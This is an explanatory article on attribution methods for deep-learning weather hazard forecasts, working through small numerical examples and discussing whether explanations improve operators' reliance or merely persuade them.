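# Explaining AI hazard forecasts: what attribution methods show, and whether explanations earn trust or only persuade

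## Hazard forecasting models, their operators, and what it means to trust them

Hazard forecasting means predicting dangerous natural events, such as tornadoes, flash floods and wildfires, early enough for people to protect themselves. For decades weather services have relied on radar, satellites, forecasters' judgement and numerical weather prediction, in which supercomputers solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. They now also use deep-learning models. These are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the output matches decades of past weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported that its network beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 comparisons. The network produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

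A network like this does not explain its forecasts. GraphCast contains 36.7 million numbers set during training, and a meteorologist who read them all would still not know why it forecast a cyclone for Thursday. Researchers have therefore developed methods that trace a forecast back to the places, times and variables in the input that most affected it, and often show these as a coloured overlay on the map. The methods are meant to help operators, the professionals who use a model to make decisions, such as forecasters who issue warnings. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme, recommends adopting and evaluating such methods "to foster trust and reliable decision-making". These goals are separate, because a forecaster can come to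 trust a model more while making worse decisions.

### Maps stacked over time

A spatio-temporal model takes in maps from several times and produces a forecast in space, in time or both. In its full form, the input is an array with five axes: time, variable, height, latitude and longitude. A position on each axis identifies one number, X[t, v, h, i, j], such as the temperature (v) six hours ago (t) at the height where the air pressure is 500 hectopascals (h), above a grid point near Oklahoma City (i, j). An attribution gives each of these numbers a score for how much it contributed to one output.

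GraphCast covers the globe with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Each point has six atmospheric variables at 37 pressure levels and five surface variables, or 227 values in all, so one state of the weather contains 235,680,480 numbers. The network takes in two states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, so a complete attribution for a single output would have about 471 million scores, one for each input number. Because surface variables have no height axis, programmers tend to merge variable and height into one list of "channels".

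Models for a single storm are smaller and less regular. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (Erickson, McGovern and Hill, 2026) describes a model that covers a square 128 kilometres on a side, with one grid point per kilometre. Its input is 15 radar maps, taken two minutes apart in the half hour before a tornado forms, plus ten maps of the storm's surroundings, such as wind shear, temperature and moisture, for a total of 409,600 numbers. Only the radar maps form a time series, since the other ten are a single snapshot from the previous hour's run of a physics-based model. The output is 15 radar maps for the next half hour, with a probability distribution at every point.

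Sometimes data preparation removes the time axis before the network receives the data. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, predict the chance of severe weather two to six hours ahead. They start from 18 parallel runs of a physics-based storm model with output every five minutes. They keep only the maximum over time for measures of storm strength, the average over time for the environment, and summary statistics across the runs. The network receives 63 maps of 96 by 96 points. An explanation of its forecast can therefore point to a place and a variable, but not to a moment in the forecast window.

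### How networks process the maps

A convolutional network slides a small filter across the map, computing a weighted sum of the values around each point with the same weights everywhere. Further layers repeat this on the previous layer's output, so later layers cover wider areas. The storm models of Erickson and colleagues and of Flora and colleagues are both U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the maps step by step to capture large patterns and then enlarge them again. Skip connections, which link the two halves directly, preserve fine detail.

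Recurrent networks process the maps in order and carry a memory from one to the next. In *Convolutional LSTM Network*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave every grid cell its own memory. Adjustable gates control how much new information enters the memory, how much old information stays and how much is passed on. Each cell's update also depends on its neighbours, so the network can represent a rain band moving from cell to cell. A larger filter covers more distant neighbours and can capture faster motion.

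A graph network stores data at points joined by lines and repeatedly updates each point by combining its values with those of the points it connects to. GraphCast moves the weather from the latitude–longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, with short and long connections, runs 16 rounds of updates and moves the result back to the grid. A transformer instead computes from the data how much weight each region should give to each of the others. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) applies a transformer to the atmosphere in three dimensions, with 13 pressure levels. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the ECMWF's own model, which combines a transformer in the middle with graph networks at both ends.

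The choice among these designs seems to affect accuracy less than the training data or the training method does. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) ranks design last among the sources of forecast error at current operational scales, and finds that different designs share more than 58% of their error variance even at day 15. Two networks can still reach the same forecast in different ways, so an explanation of one may be false of the other.

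Global models reach long lead times by autoregression, which means they make the forecast in steps and feed each step's output back as input for the next. AIFS computes the weather six hours ahead from the present state and the state six hours ago. It then treats its own forecast as the present and repeats, 40 times for a ten-day forecast. Small errors compound over these steps, and *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) describes how quickly this can reduce a model's skill. It also describes two remedies. One is to train the network on chains of its own forecasts, up to 72 hours long in the case of AIFS, though this usually makes the maps blurrier. The other is to train separate networks for different step lengths. Pangu-Weather has networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can forecast a week ahead in seven steps instead of 168.

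Autoregression also complicates explanation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that errors that spread from step to step affect the explanations as well as the predictions. If a method explains only the last step of a ten-day forecast, it traces day ten back to the model's predictions for the preceding hours rather than to observations.

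### One storm, one decision

Forecasters at local offices of the US National Weather Service use ProbSevere, a set of models that estimate each storm's probability of producing severe weather within the next hour. The models are boosted decision trees, which are simpler than neural networks but inform the same decision. *ProbSevere v3*, the project page of CIMSS, the Wisconsin institute that develops the system, lists separate probabilities for hail of at least an inch, gusts of at least 50 knots, a tornado, and any of these. According to CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025), an inner outline around the storm changes colour with the probability of any severe weather, and an outer one with the probability of a tornado. Moving the mouse over the storm displays the probabilities and the predictors' values. This list is not an attribution, because it does not show how much each predictor contributed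 to the probabilities.

The US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL, 2015) described a storm whose probability rose from 20% to 97% in about twenty minutes, while a radar pattern typical of large hail developed. Suppose our forecaster's storm is at 60% and rising. The forecaster compares that figure with the radar, the surrounding air, any spotter reports and memories of similar evenings, then issues a warning or holds off.

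A warning followed by severe weather is a hit, and a warning followed by none is a false alarm. Severe weather without a warning is a miss. In the remaining case, the forecaster correctly issues no warning for a storm that doesn't become severe. Lowering the probability threshold for a warning catches more of the dangerous storms but produces more false alarms. Flora and colleagues note that for rare events a miss often does more harm than a false alarm, which argues for a lower threshold. The model's probability alone can't determine the right threshold, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the people in the storm's path.

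A forecast of 60% can also be called right or wrong only after someone has turned the probability into a yes or a no and compared it with what happened. When a well-calibrated model gives storms a 60% chance of producing a hazard, four in ten of them should produce none.

The forecaster might also see a saliency map, which overlays sensitivity or attribution scores on the radar image. If the brightest patch falls on the hook-shaped echo that often accompanies a tornado, the forecaster recognizes the shape and becomes more willing to warn. Whether that is good depends on whether the hook drove the model's output and whether such maps are rarer when the model is wrong.

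### What makes an explanation good

An overlay of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model is trained. A person can read the rules of a small decision tree directly, without such a method. Higgs and colleagues distinguish local explanations of one forecast from global explanations of the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The forecaster with a storm on the screen needs a local explanation, while a developer who suspects that the model handles winter storms badly will want a global one.

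They also distinguish sensitivity from attribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly, whereas attribution divides the output itself among the inputs. The two can differ sharply. For example, a model might predict a storm only when the air is moist, but stop responding to added moisture once there is plenty. On a very humid day, its sensitivity to moisture is near zero, yet moisture accounts for much of the forecast when compared with a dry day. A forecaster who mistakes a sensitivity map for an attribution map, or the reverse, will draw the wrong conclusion even though the calculation is correct.

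Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person acting on it believes it reflects the model's reasoning.

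The same can happen with storms. If every training image had the tornado in the middle, a network could learn to predict a tornado for whatever lies in the middle. An overlay that highlighted the hook echo there would satisfy a tornado expert while hiding the flaw. (Erickson and colleagues include shifted copies of their images, so the tornado is not always central.) Higgs and colleagues also warn that an explanation can agree with what a scientist already believes and still misrepresent the model.

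Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon notice the pattern and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. A faithful explanation can also be useless if a busy forecaster can't make sense of it.

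Faithfulness therefore has to be measured by testing the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. They use stand-in measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Plausibility is easier to achieve, and people have reasons to want it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) counts persuasion among the purposes of explanation between people, along with teaching and assigning blame, and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

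### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, while reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the operator acts on the model's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the research on both and stress that they can diverge. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust it and still have to use it. A forecaster tracking six storms on an understaffed shift may well be in the latter position.

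Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are errors of reliance, whatever the operator feels about the model. CIRA (2025), a research institute in Colorado, summarises work by Wirz and colleagues, who argue that users judge for themselves when a model is trustworthy and that time pressure and high stakes can change their judgement. Developers cannot build that judgement into the software in advance.

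Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in a model is warranted if it comes from the model's actual ability to do what people count on it to do. To test this, they propose measuring trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If the trust came from a polished display, it will stay the same. They add that trusting a model to be correct depends more on access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones than on its average performance.

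Experiments can therefore define warranted trust as relying on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. The bigger the difference, the better warranted the trust. Persuasion is a rise in acceptance that does not depend on whether the model is right.

### A hundred warnings

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. An AI system issues 100 warnings, of which 80 turn out right and 20 wrong. One operator reviews them without explanations, and an equally skilled operator reviews the same warnings with explanations.

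| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right warnings accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong warnings accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All warnings accepted | 68 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 76 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 35 points | 10 points |
| Cost, if a wrong acceptance costs 3 and a wrong rejection 1 | 44 | 56 |

A correct decision is either an accepted right warning or a rejected wrong one. Without explanations there are 60 + 12 = 72 of these, and with explanations 72 + 4 = 76. The second operator makes more correct decisions but is much worse at telling right warnings from wrong ones, so reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a success. Acceptance rises by 15 points for right warnings and by 40 for wrong ones. Part of that difference could arise because acceptance of right warnings starts at 75%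 and cannot rise by 40 points, but the odds of acceptance show the same pattern, tripling for right warnings and increasing sixfold for wrong ones.

Accuracy still improves because correct warnings are four times as common as wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 warnings without looking would be right on 80, more than either operator, but would show no gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong warnings.

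If wrongly accepting a warning costs three times as much as wrongly rejecting one, the first operator's 20 wrong rejections and 8 wrong acceptances cost 20 + 3 × 8 = 44, and the second's 8 wrong rejections and 16 wrong acceptances cost 8 + 3 × 16 = 56. That ratio would suit a case in which acting on a false alarm is very expensive, such as evacuating a hospital. The two operators' costs are equal at a ratio of 1.5 to one, and below that the explanations save money. If misses are the worse mistake, as they often are with tornadoes, even explanations that merely persuade can do some good, because they push a hesitant operator towards warning. But they would do the same with a worse model, where the push would do harm.

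Trust ratings would not reveal any of this. Suppose the second operator, who accepts 88 warnings rather than 68, also reports more trust. A third operator might report the same trust and also accept 88 warnings, but those would include all 80 right ones and only 8 wrong ones. This operator would make 92 correct decisions at a cost of 24. The central question about explanations of hazard forecasts is whether they help operators tell right warnings from wrong ones, as the third operator does, or only make them readier to agree.

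The usual definitions of over- and under-reliance can also mislead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that appears in the second operator's results. The operator makes 76 correct decisions and the AI makes 80, which suggests that the operator relies on it too little. But in 16 of the 24 mistakes, the operator accepts a wrong warning, which suggests too much reliance.

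They resolve it by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The third operator provides a rough benchmark, since 92 correct decisions is the most anyone could reach while accepting 88 warnings. The second operator falls 16 short of that. The first operator, who accepted 68 warnings, could have reached 88 correct decisions and also falls 16 short. By this count, the choosing is as poor as before and only the level of acceptance has changed, whereas the gap in acceptance rates suggests that the choosing got worse. Guo and colleagues' actual calculation is less strict, because they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, not perfect hindsight, and count reliance only when the person and the AI at first disagreed.

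That requires knowing what people thought before they received the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 recorded an initial decision. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used participants without special expertise, so they provide little evidence about professional forecasters.

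The invented numbers are extreme, but a milder version occurs in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When most advice is correct, a general rise in agreement can produce gains of that size.

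## How attribution methods divide a forecast among places, times and variables

An attribution method produces a set of scores to explain one number at a time, but a weather model like GraphCast outputs millions of numbers. The user therefore starts by choosing a target, a single number calculated from the output, such as the average rainfall over a town six hours into the forecast.

### Choosing the target

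Attribution methods explain a single number, f(x) = τ(F(x)), where F(x) is the model's forecast from input x and τ is the rule that reduces the forecast to that number. The rule can pick out one output value or take a sum, mean or weighted combination of several. Higgs and colleagues point out that most methods need a differentiable target, one that changes smoothly with the input. These methods can explain the amount of rain, but not whether it exceeds a warning threshold, because that target jumps between 0 and 1 and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

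*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) describes software that explains forecasts from Aurora, a global weather model. The user chooses a variable, a height, a time, and either a point or a box on the map. If the user chooses a box, the software averages the forecast over it. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) examines Xynthia, a 2010 cyclone that killed more than 50 people in Europe. The forecast quantity it explains is the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead, calculated as half the sum of the squared eastward and northward winds at each grid point and then averaged over the bay.

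A badly chosen target, such as mean rainfall over a town, can miss what the user cares about. Forty millimetres of rain in one of four grid cells and none in the others has the same mean as ten millimetres in all four, but is more likely to cause a flash flood. An input that only moves the rain from the north of the town to the south doesn't change the mean, so its gradient is zero even if the move matters greatly to the people living there.

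Researchers who study failed forecasts often use the error as the target of attribution. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) adds up the absolute differences between the forecast and the actual weather over a chosen region and set of variables, then traces the total back to the initial conditions. This can show where a forecast went wrong, but only once the actual weather is known, so it can't help a forecaster while a storm is still approaching.

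A model small enough to work out by hand will show how the methods differ. Let A be the rain now in the cell over a town, and B the rain in the neighbouring cell one time step earlier. The forecast for the town is

f = A·B + 0.5·A.

In a simple example, a model forecasts rain as A/2 + A × B, where A is the present rain at a site and B is the rain next door. Half of the present rain persists, and the second term adds more if it is also raining next door. With A = 2 and B = 3, the forecast is 1 + 6 = 7. The 1 comes from A alone. The 6 is harder to divide between A and B, because it disappears if either is zero.

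### Gradient saliency

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the target changes as input xᵢ changes. For A it is B + 0.5 = 3.5, and for B it is A = 2, so an extra 0.1 of rain over the town would raise the forecast by 0.35, and an extra 0.1 next door would raise it by 0.2. The gradient measures sensitivity and does not divide the 7 among the inputs, although the saliency maps that display it look much like attribution maps.

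To compute the gradient, the software runs the model forward and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the target to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. This procedure, called backpropagation, is also used to train the network, but here the network's internal numbers stay fixed. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025), modern AI software can do this with a single function call. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input at once, whereas changing GraphCast's inputs one by one would take 471 million extra forecasts.

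In an autoregressive forecast, the backward pass can run through all the steps. Baño-Medina and colleagues' model forecasts six hours at a time, so the gradient for Xynthia passes through six copies of the network. Computing this gradient took minutes on one ordinary processor. Koprolin and colleagues also trace later forecasts back to the original input rather than to the model's intermediate predictions.

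Researchers can also record the gradient at each earlier time. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, did this for a simulated fluid heated from below, with the mean temperature of a small region at step 20 as the target. In the physics-based version of the calculation, the early sensitivity forms a long band some distance from the region, along the edge of a current that later flows into it. The band contracts towards the region as the target time approaches. Unlike a single map, a series of maps like this shows the route by which the early state affects the forecast.

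Gradients depend on units. If input A has a gradient of 3.5 and typically varies by 1, while B has a gradient of 2 and typically varies by 4, their gradients per typical variation are 3.5 × 1 = 3.5 and 2 × 4 = 8, so B overtakes A. Software usually standardises a weather network's inputs by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers can therefore report gradients per physical unit, such as per kelvin, or per standard deviation. Baño-Medina and colleagues show both. Per standard deviation, Xynthia's forecast winds are much more sensitive to geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, than to the other variables.

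### The same calculation in meteorology

Meteorologists already calculate gradients like these from physics-based models, using a program called an adjoint. The adjoint starts with the sensitivity of the target to the final weather and works backwards in time to find its sensitivity to the initial state. A single run gives the sensitivity of a forecast score to the whole initial state, as *Efficient methods for computing observation impact in 4D-Var data assimilation* (2013) explains. Weather centres use adjoint runs in data assimilation, which combines new observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the present weather, and to decide where extra observations would help most.

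Higgs (2026) describes saliency as an adjoint-style calculation applied to a neural network. Let J be the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which for GraphCast would be far too big to write out. An adjoint and a backward pass both multiply the transpose of J by the gradient of the target, without building J. Meteorologists use the tangent linear model to multiply J itself by a small change in the input, which gives the response of every output to that change. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, use the equivalence between adjoints and backward passes to apply existing weather-centre diagnostics to GraphDOP, an ECMWF network that learns directly from observations.

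Programmers have to write and maintain an adjoint for a physics-based model, which is hard for processes such as cloud formation, while neural-network software computes gradients automatically. Baño-Medina and colleagues also argue that backpropagation does not assume that small disturbances grow linearly, so researchers could use it for forecasts beyond about five days, where adjoints usually fail.

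But a gradient is a derivative however the software computes it, so it predicts only the effect of small changes. This is why Chen and colleagues describe the network's gradient as a local, first-order response. In the two-cell model, the gradient predicts that raising both A and B by 1 will add 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 to the forecast. The forecast actually rises by 6.5, from 7 to 13.5, because the two increases reinforce each other. In long forecasts, the gradients themselves can also drift.

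Chen and colleagues also stress that the gradient describes the network, not the atmosphere. If a network has learned a false relationship, an exact gradient will show it. This is useful to a developer looking for faults but may mislead a meteorologist who is used to reading adjoint maps as descriptions of atmospheric physics.

### Input times gradient

The gradient says nothing about how much rain there was. Input times gradient includes it by multiplying the two:

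score = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input requires one backward pass and one multiplication per input. In a linear model without a constant term, each product is exactly that input's contribution. In the two-cell model, A scores 2 × 3.5 = 7 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. These add up to 13, although the forecast is 7, because the method counts the 6 that A and B produce together twice, once for each cell.

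Higgs and colleagues explain that the method approximates the difference between the forecast for the actual input and the forecast for an input of all zeros. This implicit baseline represents no rain when the input is raw rainfall, and average weather when the inputs are standardised. A standardised variable close to its average therefore scores close to zero, however strongly the forecast depends on it.

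Data preparation alone can therefore change which input ranks first. Suppose that average rain is 1 in both cells, with a standard deviation of 1. The standardised inputs are then 1 for A and 2 for B, and the gradients stay at 3.5 and 2. The scores become 3.5 and 4, so B now ranks first. The forecast is the same either way, and a user who sees only the map can't tell whether the programmer standardised the inputs.

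### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit and removes the double counting. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the software moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by that input's total change:

score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The path starts from a baseline of no rain in either cell and runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for A is 3α + 0.5, which averages 2, and A rises by 2, so its score is 4. The gradient for B is 2α, which averages 1, and B rises by 3, so its score is 3. The scores add up to 7, the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast of zero. This property is called completeness. The method splits the 6 that requires rain in both cells equally between A and B.

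Averaging gradients along a path also deals with saturation, which can make a storm model's gradient for moisture nearly zero on a humid day. The path from dry to humid air includes the range where added moisture changes the forecast.

The scores change if the baseline is (1, 1), an ordinary drizzly day on which the model predicts 1.5. The average gradients along the path are 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, while A rises by 1 and B by 2. The scores are therefore 2.5 for A and 3 for B, which add up to 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. B now scores higher than A, the reverse of the result with the dry baseline. Both results are correct, since the dry baseline is used to explain the forecast's difference from 0 and the drizzly baseline its difference from 1.5. B also departs further from an ordinary day than A does.

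Higgs and colleagues describe a climate example in which Mamalakis and colleagues used three baselines to explain a network's prediction of a 15.4 °C average global temperature. With a baseline of zero, the high scores were in the tropics and subtropics. With the average temperature map for 1850–1880, they were over land and the mid-latitude oceans. With the map of a year only slightly warmer than the one in question, the scores were small everywhere. Someone who saw only one of these results might well mistake it for a general account of which regions matter to the network's predictions.

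A weather forecast has no obvious neutral input. Candidates include the average weather for the date, another run of the same forecast and a smoothed copy of the current weather map. Koprolin and colleagues blur the input horizontally. The broad weather pattern is almost the same in the original and blurred maps, so it gets little credit and the scores mostly reflect local detail. Blurring therefore seems a poor choice when the broad pattern is itself the hazard, as in a continental heatwave.

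For a forecaster who sees a storm's probability rise from 20% to 60%, the most useful baseline may be the previous input. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) takes this approach with economic forecasts. It uses the first run's inputs as the baseline and the second run's as the end point, so the scores add up to the change between the two forecasts. The same method could attribute a change in a storm forecast to what has changed in the inputs since the last scan.

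Software approximates the integral with an average over n points on the path, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. With 64 points, Koprolin and colleagues found that the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by 0.02% to 3% in their test cases. This comparison tests the numerical accuracy of the sum, but it can't show whether the scores went to the right places. Some points on the path may also be maps that no real atmosphere could produce.

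Weather centres have long used a closely related method to measure how much each observation improved a forecast. They multiply the difference between the observation and the model's prediction of it by the average of two gradients of the forecast error, one with the new observations and one without. This is integrated gradients calculated from only the two ends of the path. Laloyaux and colleagues calculate it for GraphDOP with a well-chosen baseline, the 12-hour forecast that the model made from the previous batch of observations, so the score covers only what an observation added to that forecast. A negative score means that the observation reduced the error.

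Complete scores divide the forecast among its inputs but do not show how to change it. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) gives the example f = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The forecast is 2, and integrated gradients from zero gives each input a score of 1. But raising both inputs in proportion to their scores does not change the forecast. The gradient is (1, −1), which shows that raising x₁ and lowering x₂ would increase it. A researcher who wants to know what would have weakened a storm therefore needs the gradient.

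### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The software starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the forecast. An input's score is the average change from switching it, taken over every possible order.

With two inputs there are two orders. If A goes first, the forecast rises from 0 to 1, and B then raises it from 1 to 7. If B goes first, the forecast stays at 0, and A then raises it to 7. A's average is (1 + 7)/2 = 4 and B's is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. For d inputs, the same average is

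score = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

The scores match those of integrated gradients, both here and with the (1, 1) baseline. Higgs and colleagues say that the two methods often agree closely on real data if they use the same baseline, but can diverge when inputs interact strongly. Changing the model to f = A²·B makes them diverge. The forecast is then 12, and integrated gradients from zero gives A 8 and B 4, because A enters the product twice. Shapley values give each input 6, because the forecast is zero if either input is missing.

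Shapley values need no gradients, so they work for any model, but calculating them exactly takes up to 2ᵈ model runs for d inputs. Twenty inputs need about a million runs. Flora and colleagues' severe-weather model would need about nine quintillion, even if each of its 63 maps were treated as one input. SHAP is a family of faster ways to calculate or estimate these values. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the possible sets of inputs. TreeSHAP is a fast method for decision trees, which ProbSevere uses. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines. For example, it gives A 3.25 and B 3 when the dry and drizzly baselines are used in equal proportion.

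The baseline can be a collection of weather maps, and the choice of collection matters as much as the choice of a single map. In a three-variable model of chaotic flow, when Higgs and colleagues drew replacement values only from states close to the one they were explaining, their SHAP scores came to resemble gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the forecast value itself and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides the amount it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If neuron j has activity aⱼ and its connection to neuron k has weight wⱼₖ, its contribution is zⱼₖ = aⱼ·wⱼₖ, and the relevance it receives is

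Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to constants in the network. This takes one backward pass, but the programmer has to choose from several rules for each kind of layer.

If a neuron outputs 5 because moist air contributes +8 and a dry layer contributes −3, the basic rule assigns them 8 and −3. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator so that the shares don't become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Adding 0.1 gives 7.8 and −2.9. The gamma rule favours positive contributions, and at a strength of 1 it gives 6.2 and −1.2. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule keeps only positive contributions, so it assigns 5 to moist air and 0 to the dry layer.

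Under that last rule, the map would not show that dry air was holding the storm back. Higgs and colleagues advise against the rule where opposing influences matter, as they usually do in weather. They accept it in a study that simulated radar images from satellite data, because the output could not be negative and the researchers cared most about extremes.

The rules above are for weighted sums, but the two-cell model contains a product. Real networks contain products too, such as when a recurrent network's gate multiplies a signal. One rule splits the relevance of a product equally, which gives A 3 + 1 = 4 and B 3. Another, common for gates, assigns all of it to the signal. Under that rule, A receives 7 and B receives 0 if B is the gate, while A receives 1 and B receives 6 if A is the gate. The model computes the same function in every case, so the differences come entirely from how the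 network was built and the choice of rule.

### Grad-CAM, with time included

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, was developed for image classifiers. It works on a layer inside a convolutional network rather than on the input. That layer contains feature maps, each recording where a learned pattern appears. If the network's filters slide through time as well as space, each feature map also has a time axis, and Grad-CAM extends to it directly.

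The software first calculates the gradient of the target with respect to every value in feature map Mₖ, then averages these gradients over all times and places to get one weight, αₖ. It adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L(t, i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Mₖ(t, i, j)).

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the input. The cost is one backward pass as far as the chosen layer.

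Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map, which discards where and when the network was sensitive. Suppose positions A and B in one feature map have activations of 2 and 3 and gradients of 3.5 and 2. The average gradient is 2.75, so A scores 2 × 2.75 = 5.5 and B scores 3 × 2.75 = 8.25. B scores higher only because it rained harder there. With many feature maps the effect is weaker, but Grad-CAM still tends to highlight places where a pattern is strong, whether or not the forecast depends on the pattern there.

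The Grad-CAM map is also coarse. If a deep layer has 8 by 8 values for a square 128 kilometres on a side, each value covers a block 16 kilometres wide, much bigger than a hook echo. By that stage the network has mixed its variables, so Grad-CAM can't separate temperature from moisture. If the network takes in all the input times as channels, its first layer mixes the times as well, so Grad-CAM can't separate those either. In a U-Net, fine detail can also bypass the deep layer through the skip connections, and a map of that layer will miss it.

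### Occlusion

Occlusion removes part of the input and runs the model again. The score for a block of the input is

score = f(x) − f(x with the block replaced).

A block can cover an area, a span of time, some of the variables, or all three. In the two-cell model, setting A to zero lowers the forecast from 7 to 0, and setting B to zero lowers it from 7 to 1. The scores are therefore 7 for A and 6 for B, which counts the shared 6 twice. Input times gradient gives the same scores because the model is linear in each cell when the other is fixed.

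Removing inputs one at a time can understate their importance when one can stand in for another. If a forecast is the larger of inputs A and B, and both are 3, removing either leaves the forecast at 3. Both inputs score zero, although the forecast depends entirely on them. Neighbouring cells and successive radar scans often contain nearly the same information, so removing one small block at a time can make a whole rain band look unimportant. Removing larger blocks avoids this but gives a less detailed map.

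Computing time depends on the number of blocks. For Erickson and colleagues' tornado model, blocks that each cover 16 by 16 kilometres and three radar scans would divide the radar input into 8 × 8 × 5 = 320 pieces, which would require 321 model runs. For GraphCast, ten-degree squares at both input times make 1,296 pieces, even if each contains every variable and height. A ten-day forecast takes up to a minute, so running one for each piece could take most of a day on one machine.

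Setting rain to zero is harmless enough, but setting pressure or temperature to zero produces an impossible atmosphere. Koprolin and colleagues therefore replace hidden values with those from the blurred map. They also use RISE, which hides many random combinations of areas and measures how much the forecast rises when a given place is visible. With A and B each visible half the time, the forecast averages 4 when A is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so A scores 4. For B the averages are 3.5 and 0.5, so B scores 3.

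Random masks thus divide the 6 evenly, at least in this small case, but they need many runs. The average correlation between maps from two independent sets of masks was about 0.06 with 32 masks and only 0.68 with 1,024. Koprolin and colleagues do not use the method for long autoregressive forecasts, where every mask would require a complete new forecast.

The table sets the results for the two-cell model side by side.

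| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Cost with d inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.5 | 2 | not meaningful | one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | 7 | 6 | 13 | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 7 | one backward pass per point on the path |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | one backward pass per point on the path |
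| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 7 | up to 2ᵈ runs |
| LRP, product split equally | 4 | 3 | 7 | one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM, one feature map | 5.5 | 8.25 | 13.75 | one backward pass |
| Occlusion to zero | 7 | 6 | 13 | one run per block, plus one |
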